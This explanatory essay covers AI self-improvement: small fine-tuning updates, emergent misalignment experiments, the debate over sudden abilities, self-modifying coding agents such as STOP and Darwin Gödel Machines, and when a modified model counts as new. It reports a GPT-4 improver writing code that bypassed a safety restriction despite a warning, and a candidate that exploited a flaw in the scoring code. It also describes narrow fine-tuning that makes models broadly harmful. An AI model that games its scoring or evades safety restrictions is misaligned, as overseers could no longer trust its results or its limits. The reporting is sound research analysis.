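Thirteen numbers thus gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training. They changed a very large number of the model's weights in a coordinated way, not just 13 of them, so the change is small in the sense that it takes little information to describe.

The result also depended on the method and the model. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, the model scored 83 percent on GSM8K instead of 91. Very small updates improved Llama models much less than Qwen models. Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, in which case it had less to learn from the update.

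### Whether the ability was already there

A method for solving mathematics problems probably does not fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer, which helps with problems of this kind.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a large gain from very little data. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, each with a written chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned a Qwen model of 32 billion weights on them. The resulting model outscored o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning on the examples took little compute, but the result also depended on pretraining,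 which took much more, and on a stronger model that wrote the chains of reasoning.

The s1 experiment also improved the model's performance without changing its weights. When the model tried to finish, the software added "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. This raised its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 50 to 57 percent.

A more direct way to find out whether training added an ability is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, it has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 256. Training that raises the success rate to 60 percent makes a solution much more dependable, but the original model could already produce it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did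 better when each model had one attempt, but that the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. However, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that the original never solved in any of the attempts it was given. Short runs of reinforcement learning therefore seem mostly to make existing abilities more dependable, while long ones can sometimes add new abilities.

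In practice, the difference may not matter much. If a project contains five problems like the one above, the original model gets all five right on the first attempt about three times in a billion. The trained model does so about 8 percent of the time. A user who cannot check 256 attempts at each problem would reasonably say that the model has gained an ability.

### Narrow training with broad effects

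Small changes can also cause unwanted behaviour beyond the task a model was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The effect therefore depended on the intent the examples suggested, as well as on the code itself.

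The effect extends beyond harmful behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* summarises later work by the same group in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to act as though it were in the 19th century in other contexts too.

A very small adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a single rank-1 adapter and reported a sharp transition during training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that one such fine-tuning run, with a somewhat larger adapter, takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor.

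Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied how sudden and how reversible the change is. They trained a Qwen model of 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Harmful answers to unrelated questions rose quickly in the first phase. In the second phase they dropped after only 40 safe examples, and they stayed low even when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They also did not find a consistent match between behaviour and the internal transition that Turner and colleagues had reported.

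In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual relation. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased logarithmically as the model's loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried different learning-rate schedules to get a model to learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but none made a meaningful difference. Earlier work they cite suggests this is because training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrowly misaligned one. In terms of the first-order approximation, moving the weights in the direction that makes financial advice riskier also has a large effect on answers to other questions.

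The same experiments give some evidence that the bad behaviour was partly present before the narrow training. A model's internal signals before that training predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions would be afterwards. Its later scores also correlated weakly with those of the pretrained model, before any safety training. The training data still made a difference, so fine-tuning does more than undo safety training. Even well-meant data can have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, it became somewhat misaligned, though less than after training on the least popular ones.

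Developers may at least be able to predict how far such a change will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that after training on medical questions, models' rate of unsafe answers about home repairs rose with their rate of unsafe medical answers, along the same line for several models. Most training choices moved a model along this line without changing its slope. Restricting training to deeper layers generally made the slope shallower, so the model could learn as much about the medical questions while less of the behaviour spread.

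### Small gains over long tasks

A modest gain in reliability can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a task with many steps. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An update that raises p from 99 to 99.5 percent raises the chance of completing 100 steps from about 37 to 61 percent.

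| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

The last column is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, but barely changes its success rate on ten-step tasks.

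A developer could miss this gain. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 single steps, the older one will fail about ten times and the newer one about five. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. Tests on longer tasks would show the gain more clearly, but they cost more to run.

Real agents do not fit the formula exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes. If a model with a 1 percent error rate corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Learning to check its work may take only a small change in behavior, as the experiment with "Wait" suggests. But errors can also cluster. If the model cannot do one of the 100 steps at all, becoming more reliable on the other 99 will not help it complete the task.

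### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

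Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the choice of measurement. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If larger models get each digit right 50, then 70, then 90 percent of the time, they score 3, 17 and 59 percent on whole answers, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden jump from near zero. They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they measured GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth.

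This explains many sharp curves, but they still matter. A bank transfer with four of its five digits correct is still wrong. When people need the whole answer to be correct, a jump in fully correct answers affects them, even if a better measure would have let the developer predict it.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother measures. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes and tested them at many checkpoints. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to improve. This held across model sizes and under measures that give partial credit. The loss itself fell smoothly, so the abrupt change was in how performance depended on loss.

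Whether a model learns a task can also depend on its random seed, the arbitrary starting number that makes one training run differ from another. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small models with different seeds. For some tasks, most copies either learned the task or failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew, so the probability of success can be continuous even when individual models either have the ability or lack it. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could see a jump at a size where the seed happens to lead to success.

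Most of these studies compare separately trained models, so they give little evidence of what one small update can do. Sudden changes within a single run are more relevant. In *Grokking*, Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on problems such as division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. One network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do equally well on examples it had not seen. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a network of this kind and found that it had gradually built a general method while its score on new examples was still poor. The score rose sharply as training removed what the network had memorised.

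Larger language models have abrupt phases as well. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that the ability to pick up and continue patterns from a prompt improves quickly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With a million tokens per training step, that improvement would be spread over 2,500 steps, which is sudden compared with a run of hundreds of thousands of steps but is not the result of any single step.

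By 2026 the dispute had extended to misalignment. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. A coherent answer whose alignment rating slips from 31 to 29 is therefore newly counted as misaligned. They argue that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure comparable to the number of wrong digits, which makes it hard to tell whether a sharp rise is real. The logarithmic trend that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that much of the change is gradual.

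### Distance in weights and distance in capability

The distance a model's weights have moved is a poor measure of its progress, because two models can have very different weights and behave identically. If a programmer swaps two units inside a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, many weights change places but every output stays the same. By contrast, setting one weight of Llama-7B to zero makes the model useless, even though its weights have barely moved overall.

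Updates with similar benefits can also take very different forms. Full reinforcement learning changed a minority of the weights, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that those changes had nearly the highest possible rank. Thinking Machines achieved the same performance with changes of rank 1. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. An observer can't tell how much more the model can do from the number of changed weights or the complexity of the changes.

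A takeoff made up of small weight updates therefore need not be slow. An AI system might also improve itself more than its limited computation would suggest, if it found abilities that earlier training had left unused. The s1 result shows this can happen, since 1,000 examples were enough to produce a competitive reasoning model.

The same evidence gives reason to doubt that small updates alone could sustain a takeoff. Many of the largest gains per update relied on what the model had already learned in pretraining. A system that only drew out latent abilities would eventually run short of them, unless longer training, new data or a new model added more. Nobody has a good estimate of how much latent ability remains unused in current models.

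People who oversee such a system can't reliably tell whether the model needs testing again from the size of an update or the computation used to make it. This is a problem for laws that use computation to decide when a modified model counts as new. Morris and colleagues found that, within one family of models, larger ones needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of their best performance. They suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. If so, even smaller updates could matter as models grow.

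## Programs that rewrite their own code

An AI system can also improve the code around its weights. A model that writes software can edit both its scaffold and the program that trains it, since both are ordinary code. When training adjusts a weight, it can use a gradient to calculate which way to move it, then move it by a hundred-thousandth. Code has no gradient and changes only in discrete edits, so a programmer, human or machine, usually has to run the edited program to find out whether the edit helped.

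### Why an almost finished algorithm may be useless

A common argument against a sudden takeoff is that AI systems will first be bad at improving themselves, then mediocre, then good. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) replies that algorithms do not behave this way, because an implementation that is 99 percent finished doesn't work at all and so gives none of the benefit.

One of niplav's examples is finding which stretch of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, the obvious method compares about 500 billion stretches, while Kadane's algorithm goes through the list once. Methods of intermediate speed exist, but each is a separate algorithm, and Kadane's with a line missing will probably return wrong answers. niplav expects many more such discoveries, but cautions that the surprising algorithms people find are often faster only on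 inputs far larger than anyone needs.

Most software improves more gradually than this, partly because few programs depend on a single algorithm. If one calculation takes 10 percent of a program's running time, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole program by only 11 percent. Developers also keep the old method running until the new one passes its tests, and the tests can measure partial progress, since a program can pass 60 out of 100.

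A simple model in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can be used to show how all-or-nothing parts add up to a gradual rise. An agent has many components, some of them faulty, and it solves a task only if every component needed for that task works. If each task needs five components chosen at random, the arithmetic is the same as for the five-digit answers in the dispute over sudden abilities, with working components in place of correct digits. On a single task that needs five repairs, the first four achieve nothing, just as niplav says. But across hundreds of tasks, nearly every repair makes at least one more task solvable. niplav's argument is therefore most convincing where everything depends on one algorithm, for example if a new way of learning made the existing one obsolete.

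### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its goal, a number called utility. It also contains a proof searcher, which, according to Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), systematically generates pairs of a proof and a program. When the searcher finds a valid proof that the program would increase utility by rewriting the machine, the machine runs that program. The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher.

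Schmidhuber showed that such a rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that looks good but rules out a better one. This is because the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up any of the alternatives. But the guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* says the machine can remove slowdowns "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all".

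Requiring a proof that a change will help excludes most changes anyone would want to make to a coding agent. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how the language model reacts to it, and nobody can derive that from axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent working in another. Later systems therefore replaced proofs with tests, which made self-modification practical but also lets these systems make themselves worse.

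### An improver that works on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had the language model GPT-4 rewrite a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. In STOP, the improver also receives its own code as the program to improve:

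I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û is the average quality of the programs an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. The old improver appears twice because it works on its own code.

The practice task was to find a hidden rule that labeled ten-bit strings by whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of ones. A few of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds. It fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, and only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly.

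An improver that had been through four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On 3-SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the score rose from 21 to 75 percent. GPT-4 had proposed standard search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each further.

A change can also score well by exploiting the test. One candidate returned its answers in an unexpected format, and a flaw in the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to bypass a safety restriction in 0.42 percent of 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original program. A warning not to do so made no significant difference.

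STOP keeps one improver at a time and builds each version from the one before, so a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changes.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best version so far makes the next modification. Its score on 50 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, rose from 17 to 53 percent in 15 iterations. Over those iterations, the agent also built its own tools for editing files and finding functions in code.

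### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also modifies its own scaffold, but keeps every version that still works. It starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and repeats five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
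3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench get another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the software adds it to the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this loop for 80 iterations, producing one new agent in each. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The underlying models stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

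The score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set is likely when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it probably overstates the improvement too.

The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, and a later one could view selected lines and replace specific text. After another change, the agent tried a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt.

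The resulting family tree has many branches. On SWE-bench, many later agents descended from the 24th, while other branches brought no further progress. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. If the software had accepted only improvements, it would have discarded both and lost that line of descent. A single version number would describe this history poorly, because the 60th agent need not descend from the 59th and may be worse.

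Two comparison runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made every modification, and progress slowed after the early iterations. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the software kept only the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder.

### Better ways to choose and write edits

By 2026 several groups had extended this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places next in the same line of work, judges a parent by its descendants as well as its own score. For each agent, it counts the successes s and failures f of the whole family and draws a random number from a Beta distribution with mean

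(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 2 of 20, while agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 12 of 20. A itself has the better score, but the means are 36 percent for A's family and 55 percent for B's, so the system will usually choose B.

The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues changes the information an agent gets when it writes an edit. Earlier systems usually gave the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also give it several of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps it distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. Or it can show how an agent from another branch handled the same task. In that case the new agent learns from two branches, so its ancestry is no longer strictly a tree.

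Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict which edits were worth testing. Each run first tested 96 edits and used them to fit a simple formula that predicts an edit's result from its text and its parent's score. The formula then ranked new edits before they were run. This ranking is a rough substitute for the gradient that code lacks, but it correlated only weakly with the measured ranking (between 0.18 and 0.34).

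Both groups compared their method with the Huxley-Gödel approach, using equal numbers of test evaluations and a fixed model:

| Fixed model | Test | First scaffold | Huxley-Gödel | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% (Mendel) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% (Mendel) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, 145 unseen tasks | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% (edit ranking) |
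| GPT-4o | Polyglot, 145 unseen tasks | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% (edit ranking) |

On SWE-bench, the Mendel version solved six more tasks than the first scaffold and three more than the Huxley-Gödel version. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the search. Darzi and colleagues averaged their results over twelve runs, on tasks the search had not used, so their results are better evidence of what a typical run achieves. Still, the Mendel improvements carried over to other tasks. The scaffold developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, from 16.7 to 26.7 percent.

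Other systems make different parts editable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as developing a reviewer alongside the coding agent, with the reviewer giving feedback before the full test. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, without creating a separate successor. Its edits are discrete, but it is more like one system that keeps changing than a series of versions.

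The most ambitious extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the original, the agent looks for improvements using a fixed procedure written by people. A hyperagent can edit that procedure too. This matters outside programming, where getting better at a task such as writing poetry need not make an agent better at editing its own code.

On the full Polyglot set, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, roughly matching the original system's gain. They also improved at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. The researchers then moved agents from these two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the transferred agents had produced a grader that scored 63 percent, while the original agent's typical result was zero. Transferring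 only the part that writes modifications worked almost as well, at 62 percent. The agents had learned ways to improve agents, such as keeping records of which changes had helped.

### Where the gains level off

In the same experiment, the researchers let the transferred agents keep changing their improvement procedure for 200 iterations. Their score reached 64 percent, one point higher than after 50 iterations with the procedure held fixed. Agents that started from scratch reached 61 percent in 200 iterations, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers began with a good human-designed grader, the score rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

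Some of the larger gains come from a weak starting point. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent was deliberately simple, and the best one roughly matched good human-designed open-source agents. The first hyperagent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Fixing such problems raises scores steeply early on, and later edits cannot repeat that rise.

The fixed model is a further limit, because it does the reasoning both when the agent solves a task and when it proposes an edit. A scaffold can give the model better information and more attempts. If the scaffold can recognise a correct answer, repeated attempts can let the agent reliably solve problems that the model solves only occasionally, but they help little when success is very rare. If the model's chance of solving a problem is 0.01 percent, 20 attempts raise it to only about 0.2 percent. Better tools may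 improve the odds on each attempt, but eventually the remaining failures are on problems that require better reasoning than the model can do.

The results for different models are consistent with this. In the table above, GPT-4o with its improved scaffold solves less than half as many Polyglot tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its original scaffold. The best scaffold the Darwin Gödel Machine found for SWE-bench scored 59.5 percent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 33 percent with o3-mini, although o3-mini had done slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original scaffold. The limit can't be predicted from the starting score, though, because a simple scaffold can leave much of a model's ability unused, as Qwen's rise from 50.8 to 93.2 percent shows.

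Zhang, Hu and colleagues say the underlying model limits their system, and they suggest letting an agent rewrite its own training program as a next step. They left this out because training a new model takes a lot of computation.

### Editing the program that trains a model

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small version of that experiment, called autoresearch, in 2026. An AI agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs it, and checks whether the result is better. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the rules. The agent may edit only one file, train.py, and not the data or the code that calculates the score. Each training run lasts five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

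Within that file, the agent can change almost anything about the model and its training. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which adapted Karpathy's task, lists the network's layout, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser settings among the possible changes.

In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents using Claude Sonnet ran 75 experiments on a version of the task. The first tested the unmodified program, and seven of the 74 edits that followed were improvements. Some made training faster, so more steps fit into five minutes. Others gave the model more capacity or made each step more effective. Run one after another, the 75 five-minute training runs would take a little over six hours.

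Each edit here is discrete, but it leads to an entirely new set of weights, produced by many small training steps. The loop is not yet recursive, because the agents improved a small model that had no part in the research. Finding the earlier edits did not make Claude Sonnet better at proposing the last one, except through what it could learn from the record. A short time limit also favours changes that help early in training, which may not help in a run that lasts for weeks.

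### Whether seed AI survives deep learning

Yudkowsky's seed AI would improve itself by understanding and rewriting its source code. Sceptics argue that deep learning has made this idea largely irrelevant, because an AI that read its own weights would find nothing like the neatly separated parts of a well-organised program.

Defenders reply that the weights are more like compiled code, the version of a program that a computer runs but people rarely read. In this comparison, the source code is the network's design, the training program and the data. An AI could improve these without understanding any individual weight, and the autoresearch agents do this on a small scale.

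Rebuilding a large model is similar to recompiling a program, but far more expensive. One participant in an online debate estimated that each candidate for a general AI would cost at least $2 million to train, and that finding a good design would take several thousand candidates, for a total of billions of dollars. An AI could do most of its experiments on small models, but it would still have to check that the improvements worked at full size. Retraining is also less predictable. A compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does, while a new training run can change a model's behaviour in ways that only testing will reveal. An AI that cared about its current goals might therefore hesitate to train a successor, since it could not be sure the successor would share them.

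Editing the weights directly would avoid the computation that gradient-based training requires. Some people expect AI to learn to predict the effects of such edits, much as it learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Others doubt that an AI could find useful edits without a calculation about as demanding as computing the gradient, and think ordinary fine-tuning would take less compute. The self-editing experiments of November 2026 give each side some support. The models found useful edits without gradients, but they relied on repeated tests, and their improvements to their own weights were modest.

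An AI could also become more capable by building tools, without changing its weights. People are bad at solving large 3-SAT problems in their heads, but they have written programs that solve many of them quickly. A more capable AI could write more specialised tools of this kind and use them to build others, without needing to understand its own workings. Better tools would extend the range of problems it could solve, but the hardest cases of problems like 3-SAT appear to take exponentially longer as they grow, so large ones would probably remain out of reach.

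Pfau argues in *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* that even precise access to its own parameters would not necessarily give an AI a sudden advantage. It would still have to search through an enormous number of possible changes and work out which of them caused a better result, just as people who could edit their own neurons would not know which ones to change. Ordinary training faces the same two problems, so Pfau expects this access to make learning only somewhat more efficient.

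He makes a similar argument about an AI that chooses its own training problems. It could save some time by picking problems it finds difficult, but problems that build a general ability are hard to find. For example, situations that require long-term planning are rare and give little feedback.

The coding experiments mostly support Pfau on this point. In the runs by Darzi and colleagues, when the software tested only the first edit the model proposed, the average score stayed within about half a point of the original scaffold's. Although the model could see all the code it was editing, its first edit did not improve the code on average, and progress came from testing many edits and keeping the good ones. Pfau does not extend his argument to automated researchers, which could speed up progress without special insight into themselves, by doing much more of this searching than people can.

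## When a changed system counts as a new one

After enough edits or training steps, people have to decide whether they still have the same system. The decision matters because a test result, a safety report or a legal duty applies to a particular system and may not carry over to another. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the question to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after someone has replaced all its parts.

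The most useful criterion for deciding whether a changed system counts as a new one depends on the purpose. An engineer may only need to confirm that a file copied correctly, while a regulator wants to know whether last year's safety tests still apply. People use at least five criteria, and each works for some purposes but not others.

### Identical files

The strictest criterion treats two systems as the same only if every stored bit matches. This works well for checking copies. Moonshot can publish a hash of Kimi K2.5, a short string calculated from the whole file, and Cursor can compare it with the hash of its own download. If even one bit had changed, the two strings would almost certainly differ.

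However, the criterion is too strict for deciding whether a model is new. Pacchiardi and colleagues list changes that cannot affect a model's behaviour, such as storing it in a different format, running it on a different chip that gives the same results, or swapping two units inside a layer. If every altered file were a new model, the reinforcement learning for Composer 2 would have produced several new models an hour.

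Comparing weight files can also miss a real change. The agent that improved Kimi K3's scaffold changed none of the weights, yet the system solved more tasks afterwards.

### Identical behaviour

Another option is to count two systems as the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. This test gives the right answer for the swapped units and the new storage format. It fails when two models behave alike now but would respond differently to further training, as can happen after training on documents that link two behaviours.

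No procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. Suppose someone had a checker that could. To find out whether a program P ever finishes on an input x, they could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 0. Q behaves the same as a program that only prints 0 exactly when P finishes on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve. Rice's theorem generalises this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

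The theorem does not apply to a language model alone, because the model accepts prompts of limited length and stores numbers with limited precision. A computer could in principle compare two models on every possible prompt, but this is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. The theorem does apply to an agent that runs a model in a loop with unlimited storage, because such an agent is a general program.

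Testers therefore compare samples. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the question is whether two models give each possible answer with the same probability. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to both models, scores how similar pairs of answers are, and calculates

D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2S(A,B)

S(A,A) is the average similarity between two answers from model A, S(B,B) is the same for model B, and S(A,B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. Suppose A answers "yes" to a question 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while B answers "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise. If matching answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the three averages are 0.58, 0.50 and 0.50, so D is 0.08. Two models with the same probabilities would have a D of zero, apart from chance variation.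 To see whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often D is at least as large.

The researchers tried such tests on compressed, watermarked and fine-tuned models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, a test that simply compared strings had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights.

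*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same method to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. On two sets of difficult questions, one service's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions. A service that passes the test could still be dishonest, because its models may differ from the official ones on prompts that nobody tried. A detected difference may also be unimportant, since with enough samples the test would probably distinguish any two consecutive Composer checkpoints.

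Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider how to measure the size of a difference. One way is to compare answers question by question with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each get 70 percent of four-choice questions right should agree on about 52 percent of them. They would both be right on 49 percent and choose the same wrong answer on 3 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

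The other way is to compare capability profiles, which record how difficult a task each model can handle in several broad areas. The two measures can give different results. Two models that each get 700 of 1,000 questions right could have identical profiles even if they fail on entirely different questions, so that one is right and the other wrong on 600 of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for general-purpose models, because profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of test questions. However, a profile would miss the change if a model kept the same abilities but became much more inclined to use them harmfully, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's tendencies to its profile, but leave this to future work.

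### The same algorithm

Two programs can also behave the same way but use different methods. A program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items returns the same list as one that uses quicksort. For a million items, the first may need hundreds of billions of comparisons and the second only tens of millions. A criterion based on the algorithm counts these two programs as different. It also counts a program and its faithful translation into another programming language as the same, although their files have little in common.

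It is hard to decide which differences between programs count as differences in the algorithm. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen item, and programmers can choose that item in several ways. Some people would call the results variants of one algorithm, while others would call them different algorithms. In "When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" (2009), Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued that an algorithm cannot be defined as a set of equivalent programs, because no suitable sense of equivalence exists.

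The criterion is even less helpful for neural networks. If the algorithm is the network's architecture and the weights are its data, the first checkpoint of a training run, which produces gibberish, is the same system as the last. If the weights are part of the algorithm, every training step creates a new system.

### A shared training history

People usually identify software by its history. In "Software Is an Abstract Artifact" (2012), Nurbay Irmak argues that a piece of software is something people create at a particular time, and that it is distinct from its code, its algorithm, and any single copy or run of it. This view fits how people talk about a word processor that has kept its name for decades, although programmers have replaced most of its code. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* discusses the view in its article on the philosophy of computer science.

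Under this criterion, two AI checkpoints would count as the same model if they descend from the same large training run. Composer's five-hour checkpoints would therefore be grouped together even if the model's behaviour drifts. A developer can check whether checkpoints share a training run from its records, without running any tests.

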